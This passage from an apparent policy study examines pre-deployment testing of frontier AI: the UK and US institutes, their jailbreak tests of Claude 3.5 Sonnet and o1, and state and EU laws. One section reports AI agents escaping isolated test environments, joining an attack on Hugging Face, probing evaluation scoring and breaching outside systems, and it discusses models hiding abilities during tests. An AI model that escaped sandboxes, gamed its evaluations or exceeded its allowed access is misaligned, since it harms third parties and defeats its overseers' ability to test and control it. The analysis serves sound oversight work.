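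An embedded evaluator could find problems that a reader of published reports would miss. If the invented developer's staff had dropped a biology test to meet a launch date, an outsider with access to their plans and messages might notice within days. But an evaluator with access similar to an employee's could not block a release, and one who needs the company's permission to stay has much the same conflict of interest as an auditor the company pays. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that federal law require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and audits. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic and OpenAI can withdraw the promise, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

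## Government institutes that test models before release

Britain and the United States both set up institutes to test frontier models after the Bletchley summit and the American executive order of October 2023. Government testers, unlike embedded evaluators, do not need a company's permission to keep their jobs, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that companies lack. The institutes could test only the models that companies chose to give them, and neither could stop a release.

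### How the two institutes began

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, Britain turned its temporary Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the plan. The taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff. The taskforce had started with £100 million, and the government promised to continue its 2024–25 budget every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the need remained. The government claimed that no other country spent as much on AI safety. The initial £100 million was then worth about $125 million, less than the invented developer spent on training one model.

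The government gave two reasons for doing its own tests. Leading companies ran most evaluations of the best models themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a tester judging whether a model's advice about a pathogen would work might need to know why a past weapons programme failed, which a government would not want to tell a company.

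The same paper limited the institute's powers. The institute was "not a regulator", would not call any system safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Its evaluations would not be pass-or-fail tests. Its access to models depended on a pledge that leading companies had made to the taskforce earlier that year.

The American institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does not regulate companies. The institute was set up to develop tests and guidelines. The October order gave the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, a right to see certain test results, but developers could still refuse to let the institute test their models. Singapore also founded a similar institute, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*.

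Neither government passed a law to create its institute, and only a law could have required companies to cooperate. In the United States, bills to establish the institute in law lapsed. Starting without legal powers had advantages, because such an institute can open within weeks and a company may show more to testers who cannot block its product. But the company can also stop cooperating whenever a test becomes inconvenient.

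### The dispute over early access

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced at Bletchley that governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. In the spring of 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK institute access to any model before deployment. Only London-based Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

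Meta argued that, as an American company, it should only have to follow American rules. People at other companies worried that testing could leak trade secrets or delay a launch. The newsletter concluded that the public should not trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests.

Some readers of the newsletter doubted that the companies had broken a commitment, because nobody had published the text of one. One reader suspected that the whole agreement was the Bletchley testing statement, which contained no specific promises. Another thought there had probably been a verbal agreement, since the companies quoted by Politico had not denied it. The editors then revised the article to describe the evidence more carefully.

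The evidence supports a weaker charge than the newsletter's. The companies let Sunak announce an agreement and then mostly did not do what he had described. But without a text of the agreement, nobody can say which models it covered or how early the companies had to hand them over. Google DeepMind had cooperated earlier, but a spokesperson told Time magazine that the company shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it in March 2025.

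In August 2024 the American institute signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic under which it would receive major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and its British counterpart also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that the memoranda were not legally binding. They specified who would receive the models, a detail nobody had published about the Bletchley agreement.

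### How the institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first joint test under these arrangements covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October 2024. The two institutes had access to the model for a limited period before release and ran separate tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

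The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes the procedure. Staff first ran a practice set of tasks and checked the results for faults in the set-up, because a model may fail a task it can do if the testing software cannot process its answer. After correcting such faults, they ran the full set of tests and reviewed the results.

For many tasks, the testers turned the model into an agent, a program that takes a series of actions by itself. The testing software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. This continued until the model finished the task or reached the step limit.

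The institutes compared the results with those of the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. A new model adds little danger if people can already get the same help from one on the market. This comparison is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it can miss a gradual rise in danger. If five successive models each score 10 per cent higher than the last, the score rises by 61 per cent in total, although no single increase looks alarming.

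The American institute tested Sonnet on biology using LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of the questions, but it beat the experts on those about DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialised software. The British institute withheld its biology results.

Both institutes could usually get past the safeguards. The US institute used only publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* notes that earlier research had found the same weakness in other models.

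*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called the biology and safeguard results alarming. Its concern about the safeguards was reasonable, since anyone could have copied the public jailbreaks. The biology result is less clearly worrying, because researchers interpret DNA sequences every day for harmless reasons, and being able to do that well is far from being able to make a weapon.

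Anthropic received the first findings before it released the model, and NIST's summary mentions no changes the company made in response. Anthropic's own policy did not require it to delay the release for its stronger ASL-3 safeguards, because it had not yet judged any of its models dangerous enough to need them. The institutes published their report on 19 November, four weeks after the release, and warned readers not to take the results as a sign of whether the model was safe to release.

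### The test of o1, and what the scores meant

The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in a similar way before its release on 5 December 2024, but published no tests of its safeguards. Specialists from the National Security Agency and three other American agencies helped with the hacking and biology tests, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

The table shows the main scores. Current models are far more capable than those tested, so the scores are useful only as a record of how the testing worked.

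| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: public hacking challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" level hacking challenges solved | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improvement made to other AI models, where 100% is the best human result | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks completed | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
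| UK: general reasoning tasks completed | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Several of these differences are too small to mean much. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges in the American hacking test, and the best comparison model solved 14. The standard error of Sonnet's score is about 7 percentage points, nearly three times the gap between the models. The published figures also disagree on one score. NIST's summary gives o1's score on the British "apprentice" challenges as 36 per cent, ten percentage points below the best comparison model, but the full report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46 per cent for both models.

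Scores also depend on how many attempts count. The American testers gave o1 ten attempts at each hacking challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. If a model has a chance *p* of succeeding each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is

1 − (1 − p)^10.

Counting a hacking challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds is realistic, because an attacker who fails can usually try again. By this measure, a model with a one-in-ten chance on each attempt would solve about 65 per cent of challenges. o1 averaged 35 per cent on single attempts and solved 45 per cent of challenges when given ten. If every challenge had been equally hard for it, it would have solved almost 99 per cent with ten attempts, so it must have solved some challenges fairly reliably and had almost no chance at most of the others.

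OpenAI had given the institutes an early version of o1 that customers never used and that did not have all the safeguards planned for the public release. It often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting its output. The institutes' staff adjusted their software to help it recover, ran all the tests, found more faults and ran the tests again. The institutes acknowledged that a version better at using tools might have scored higher.

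The institutes published their findings on 18 December, almost two weeks after OpenAI released o1. The only standard the model had to meet was a risk rating of medium or lower under the company's own Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2024) applied to o1.

### New names and new masters

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* describes a focus on dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's original plan had also given priority to discrimination and effects on democracy. People who cared most about those harms had suspected in 2023 that talk of extreme risks would draw attention away from such problems, and the new focus gave them some reason to complain.

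The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this as a break with regulation imposed "under the guise of national security". But the centre still mainly tested models for dangers in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

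In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from across the government could take part, and some tests could be held in classified facilities. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American laboratory now took part, but its list did not include Meta.

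All of this remained voluntary, as did the reviews under President Trump's June 2026 order. In August the White House settled the details of a voluntary scheme for testing how well models can hack, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It still had not published those details in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to answer them. But the government could publish who must see the results, or how long a test should take, without revealing any questions.

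| Arrangement | Must the developer submit its model? | Who does the testing? | Who sees the results? | What follows from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute since 2023 | No, though leading companies promised access | The institute, sometimes with partners | The developer and the government; the public sees what the institute publishes | Nothing automatic |
| US memoranda of August 2024 | No law obliges it to | The US institute, working with the UK institute | The developer and both institutes; the public saw summaries and reports for two models | The institute suggests improvements |
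| US agreements of May 2026 | No law obliges it to | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | The developer and the government | The developer may improve the model voluntarily |

Both institutes have also moved closer to their heads of government. In July 2026 Britain transferred its institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office also leads the civil service's use of AI, so the same ministers are now responsible for promoting the technology and finding its dangers. The move may give the institute's warnings more weight, but it also gives those ministers a reason to dislike them.

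Government testers do not need a developer's money, but they can come under political pressure. There is more evidence of this in the United States. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as head of CAISI after four days. White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. By November 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

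### What a short test can miss

Both institutes warned in 2024 that users would probably find ways to get more out of the models than the testers had. Testers have a few weeks at most, while millions of users have as long as they like. Simple arithmetic shows how much can remain hidden. If *n* independent trials produce no dangerous answer, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, is about

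3 / n.

A model that gives 300 harmless answers in a row could still give dangerous answers 1 per cent of the time. If people made a million similar requests a day, it could give up to 10,000 dangerous answers daily. This calculation assumes that users ask in the same way as the testers. Determined users will try other approaches, so the real figure might be higher.

Testers also have to limit how much computing each attempt may use. In the o1 hacking test, each attempt ended after 100 messages. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears, how hard a task it can solve, and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A model may therefore score poorly only because the testers stopped early, and a criminal group or hostile state could pay to continue.

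Test results also depend on whether the model's safeguards are on. A test with safeguards on shows roughly what an ordinary user could get from the model, but a model that refuses to attempt a hacking task scores the same as one that cannot do it. A complete assessment therefore also needs a test with safeguards off, which shows what the model could do for someone who has broken through them or stolen its weights. Developers now frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none.

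LAB-Bench and the 40 American hacking challenges were both available online, so models may have remembered the answers, a problem Gary Marcus had warned senators about. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST opened a platform that grades models on data available nowhere else.

Time would be the main obstacle to testing the hypothetical model. If its developer gave an institute a version without safeguards three weeks before release, experts could check the model's instructions for growing a pathogen and might find them correct for three of the difficult steps. The institute could not test whether novices could do the work in a laboratory, because such a trial takes months. It would tell the developer that the model can provide a lot of correct information, but that nobody knows how much this would help a beginner. Neither institute has published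 a threshold at which such a result should block a release, so the developer would decide what to do.

### Models that broke out of their tests

The virtual computers used in 2024 were meant to isolate a model's actions from the outside world. In the summer of 2026, such isolation failed at two companies that were testing their models' hacking abilities. METR, which investigated the July Hugging Face breach, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

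Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during evaluations since April. The company had configured the tests wrongly. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September.

The companies ran these evaluations themselves, but the government institutes also give models hacking tasks on isolated computers, so they face the same danger. The case for pre-deployment testing in 2023 was based on the assumption that a model could do little harm before its release. If a model can attack a company during a test, regulators also need rules for testing. Requiring a licence to deploy would not have prevented these incidents, but the development licence that Anderljung and colleagues considered in 2023 might have covered them.

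The Hugging Face attack also affects how far anyone can trust test scores. METR concluded that the agents were apparently trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. A model that investigates how it will be scored may do well without having the ability being tested, or it might hide an ability until the test is over. Testers can make an evaluation look more like ordinary use, but that often means giving the model more access to real systems.

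The British institute had begun checking its own defences before the attack became public. On 7 July its engineers described using frontier models to search the institute's research platform for faulty security settings. This is a sensible precaution, though it can find only the faults that those models can detect.

### Whether the science has matured

In July 2023 Amodei told senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. That November the British government wrote that there "may be fundamental limitations in the ability of evaluations to assess risks". Between October and November 2024, experts from the British, American and Singaporean institutes met weekly while they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public sets of questions. NIST said that the aim was to learn how to test jointly, and that two of the sets were probably already too easy to distinguish good models from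 better ones.

The institutes have since gained much more practice, better access, and a better understanding of how computing limits and safeguards affect test scores. They have improved most clearly at testing safeguards. In a later exercise described by the law firm Burges Salmon, the British institute had extensive access before deployment and could see in real time how the developer's classifiers responded to its attacks. It found more than a dozen weaknesses, which led the developer to retrain classifiers and change its product.

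Testing a model's filters works well without a pass mark, because a tester who gets around a filter can show the developer how, and the developer can repair it and ask the tester to try again. If a test instead shows that a model contains dangerous knowledge about pathogens, there may be no simple repair, and somebody has to decide whether the model is too dangerous to release. More accurate tests would better inform that decision, but neither institute has the authority to make it.

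## Testing duties in California, other states and the European Union

A legislature can require developers to test their models, which neither the British nor the American institute could do. In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to test the largest models and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state laws that followed mainly require developers to publish their testing policies and follow them, while the European Union requires the tests themselves.

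### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). In its final form, the bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. A state agency could have changed the compute figures from 2027, but the dollar figures would have risen only with inflation.

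The hypothetical model, at 2 × 10^26 operations and $150 million, meets both conditions. The law would not have covered a similar model if cloud prices had fallen by more than a third before its training began. Legislators added the cost condition so that smaller companies would not be covered as computing became cheaper.

The duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass".

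Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to set out a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full text to California's attorney general on request.

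Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The same rules would have applied to using the model inside the company for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 would not cover such internal use.

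This went beyond a duty to test, but no official would have had to approve the model before its release. The developer would have judged the risk itself and sent the attorney general a signed statement within 30 days after release. If the hypothetical model reliably helped novices with three of the difficult steps in making a pathogen, the developer might have argued that its filters made the remaining risk reasonable, though a court could have disagreed later.

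From 2026, each covered developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed the law, including its duty to assess the model, but would not have had to test the model independently.

The attorney general could have sought damages, court orders and civil penalties. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or $15 million and $45 million for the invented model. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how its protocol compared with those of similar companies, so a developer could have cited poor testing across the industry in its defence.

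### What the amendments removed

The bill had been stricter earlier in the year. The March 2024 version, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), would have created a state body called the Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. In August, Wiener removed the division from the bill and gave its main tasks to an existing agency, supervised by a nine-member board.

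*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the August changes to the bill. Its author, Nathan Calvin, worked for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors. Developers would no longer have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, only to take "reasonable care". They could have specified their tests in detail before release instead of before training. This would have given them room to improve the tests, but also let them choose some details after seeing the finished model.

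The most important amendment limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a company that skipped its tests without causing either would have paid no civil penalty. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) attributes this change to a request from Anthropic and concludes that it made the bill significantly less protective.

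The final text lists court orders as a separate remedy and does not require actual or imminent harm for them, although Brookings states that the attorney general could no longer sue without such harm. The difference may have been small in practice, since Calvin notes that California courts grant such orders only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

### The arguments and the campaign

Supporters argued that the bill mostly required what the leading companies had already promised. Wiener often pointed to the companies' voluntary commitments, and a researcher at one leading company told The American Prospect that the bill's conditions "really aren't that bad". The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply with it. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

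Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, argued in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) that the bill relied on "standards that do not exist". The objection was serious, and Amodei had told the US Senate much the same about the state of testing. But a standard of reasonable care can work without settled tests. Courts already apply it to new products by asking what a sensible company would have done with the knowledge available. Nobody knew how to write a fixed pass mark, although one would have given developers more certainty.

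Sherman also said that the bill would endanger open-source models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made the related criticism that no developer can shut down a model once other people have downloaded it. The final amendments addressed her criticism by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls, but the underlying conflict over open models remained. Brookings notes that people had stripped the safeguards from open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might have found that publishing the weights of a dangerous model was itself careless. That possibility was one reason supporters wanted the law and Meta opposed it.

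Other claims about the bill were wrong. Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, promoted the claim that programmers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. An early version of the bill required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury in California means knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. Wiener removed the perjury clause anyway. Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, misread the bill's definition of a developer when it claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of how much the original training had cost.

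Both firms presented themselves as defenders of small technology companies. The American Prospect reported that both had invested in OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and had hired lobbyists with ties to Newsom. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked him for a veto. The magazine found that three of them had together received $4.2 million in donations over their careers from AI companies, their investors and other software companies in groups opposed to the bill. That total includes gifts from employees, and the three represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many such employees live. The donations are evidence of close ties to the industry, but they do not show that the money changed anyone's position.

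Despite the campaign, the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate approved the final version the next day by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

### Rival polls on one bill

Supporters of the bill cited polls in which 59 to 80 per cent of respondents backed it, while opponents cited one, promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce, in which 28 per cent did.

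| Poll, 2024 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, May | 77% | Not reported |
| AI Policy Institute (AIPI), July | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, early August | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision, promoted by the Chamber, 9–12 August | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, late August | 70% | Not reported |
| AIPI with a critic of the bill, 13–14 September | 62% | 25% |
| YouGov for a sponsor of the bill, nationwide, 11–13 September | 80% | Not reported |

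The Chamber's poll gave respondents only reasons to oppose the bill. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) prints the full questions. In one, the pollsters told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. In the next, they described a law that would expose "small startup companies" to tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and might drive employers away. That description did not mention safety tests or catastrophic harm.

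The reference to a new state agency was fair, because Wiener had not yet removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill, but the reference to small start-ups was unfair. Under the final text, a company could have faced a $20 million penalty for a first violation only if it had spent at least $200 million on training one model.

AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gave arguments from both sides, but its wording favoured the bill. It asked about liability for a company that causes a catastrophe after failing to take "appropriate precautions", and few people would want to excuse such a company. AIPI's *Poll* of early August, which asked about changes Anthropic had proposed, found 57 per cent support even among Republicans.

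In September AIPI wrote a questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62 per cent support after a description that covered audits, a new state board, the danger to open-source AI, and the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is the best of the polls because Ball, who wanted a different result, had approved the wording. It differs from the Chamber's poll by 34 points, while chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points with samples of this size.

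The 62 per cent support depended partly on how the question was asked. When the same poll named prominent people and groups on each side, 48 per cent agreed more with the supporters and 33 per cent with the opponents. Answers about whether California should act also varied with the wording. In the Chamber's poll, 51 per cent thought the federal government was best placed to set AI policy and 25 per cent chose the states. In the joint poll, 47 per cent wanted California to lead if Congress did nothing, and 34 per cent still wanted to leave it to the federal government. A person can prefer a federal law and still want a state law while there is no federal one.

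The YouGov poll had little bearing on Governor Newsom's decision on SB 1047. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) does not include the poll question, and most of the voters surveyed lived outside California and could not vote for its governor.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he objected to the bill's criteria for what to regulate.

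Newsom's main argument for the veto was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones, so a law limited to large models could give the public "a false sense of security". He was right about this gap, since a model trained only on biological data might cost far less than the bill's $100 million threshold, which the agency could not have lowered. But the gap was a reason to cover more models, and the veto left the large ones uncovered as well. The federal executive order had already set a much lower compute threshold for biological models, which was one way to fill the gap.

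Newsom also complained that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system operated in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. IBM had made a similar argument to the Senate, and both arguments have the same weakness when applied to general-purpose models.

Finally, he wanted rules based on evidence and cited the work of the US AI Safety Institute. But the bill would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance, so he did not have to choose between the bill and the institute's work. The institute also proved a weak reason to wait, since it never gained any power over companies.

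Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). Newsom may also have weighed the lobbying, the letter from members of Congress and the importance of AI companies to the state's economy. He opens his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but the message does not show how much any of these considerations influenced his decision.

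### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its three leaders. The group's report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency most. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, partly on its recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its main duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), written two days before the legislature finished with the bill, calls the bill a "very light-touch approach".

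A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, assesses its models against them, adds safeguards and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not specify any test or threshold. According to the committee, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

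Publishing a testing policy, carrying out tests and undergoing an audit are therefore separate duties, and SB 53 directly imposes only the first. A developer must carry out the tests it commits to in its own framework. If the invented developer commits to a six-week biological test, skipping it breaks the law, but a brief questionnaire is enough if that is all the developer commits to. It can also replace the test with the questionnaire, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

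Even so, SB 53 made the companies' policies legally enforceable. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignored its framework risked only its reputation. In California it now risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and it may not make materially misleading statements about whether it has followed the framework. The maximum penalty is only 0.1 per cent of the hypothetical developer's revenue, but a public lawsuit might hurt the company more.

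These duties depend heavily on revenue. The invented developer earns $1 billion a year, so it counts as large. If it earned $400 million, it would still have to publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it would not have to publish anything about the model's ability to help with pathogens.

Earlier drafts were stronger. According to the committee's analysis, legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They removed the attorney general's power to update the law's scope, so a state department can now only recommend that the legislature change it.

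Some of the new law's duties apply beyond a model's release. Large developers must regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in 2026 might qualify only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that clearly increased catastrophic risk.

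### New York, Illinois and the auditors

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The law requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

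New York's law is stricter than California's in a few respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, an office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Mondaq, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These two laws followed a wider pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 state bills affecting private AI companies that year, and found that legislators had moved from broad frameworks towards narrower rules on transparency. Only 20 of the bills had passed their legislatures or become law. Michigan, Rhode Island and Illinois also considered bills on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

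Illinois's SB 315 will add annual audits, which California's legislators approved in SB 1047 but later dropped from SB 53. Audits matter most where a company writes its own rules, because readers of its published framework cannot see whether staff followed it. But the invented developer could pass such an audit with its brief questionnaire.

The value of an audit also depends on who may perform it. A California proposal of 2025, SB 813, would have encouraged voluntary audits by letting developers cite a certified outside audit in their defence when sued. But developers would also have had a reason to look for the most lenient certified auditor, so much would have depended on how strict the state's certification was. SB 1047 had dealt with the same problem more directly, through binding regulations for auditors and penalties for those who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

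### Federal attempts to override state laws

AI companies complain that they may have to follow 50 different sets of rules, and some members of Congress have tried to prevent this. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision.

President Trump then tried to weaken the state laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. None of the proposals for mandatory federal rules had become law by late November 2026, and they differed on whether to allow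 stricter state rules.

The complaint about 50 sets of state rules is weaker for frontier testing than for other AI rules, because New York largely copied California. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. A company that wants one national standard, rather than no duties at all, can therefore have one without abolishing the state duties.

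### How general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. The draft sorted AI systems by use, with strict rules for software used in hiring or border control and few rules for most other software. General-purpose models, which have many uses, fitted this scheme as badly as they fitted IBM's proposal.

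The EU's national governments had begun to work on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT became famous. In December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, they adopted a joint position that mentioned general-purpose AI but left the detailed duties for later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, after months of public excitement about chatbots, and proposed duties for the developers of foundation models.

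In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose AI models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Negotiators settled the dispute in December with two levels of duty. Every general-purpose model needs technical documentation, with some exceptions for open-source models, and models with "systemic risk" must also undergo evaluation.

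The Act presumes that a model belongs to the stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The invented model exceeds that threshold by a factor of 20. Its mixture-of-experts version, at about 2 × 10^25, would fall under the European law but not those of California and New York. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also add smaller models based on other measures, including test results and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models that the compute threshold misses. These provisions offer something close to the flexibility that Newsom found lacking in SB 1047.

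Systemic risk covers large-scale effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Osogami notes that the definition does not explicitly mention existential risk, though a failure large enough to threaten human survival could fall within it.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardised, up-to-date methods. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, which is much the same as red teaming. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, developers should evaluate a model especially before its first release.

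The hypothetical developer therefore could not lawfully skip its biological tests and report that it had no results, as the 2023 US executive order would have allowed. But the Act does not set a test score at which release is prohibited, and no official has to approve the model before release.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

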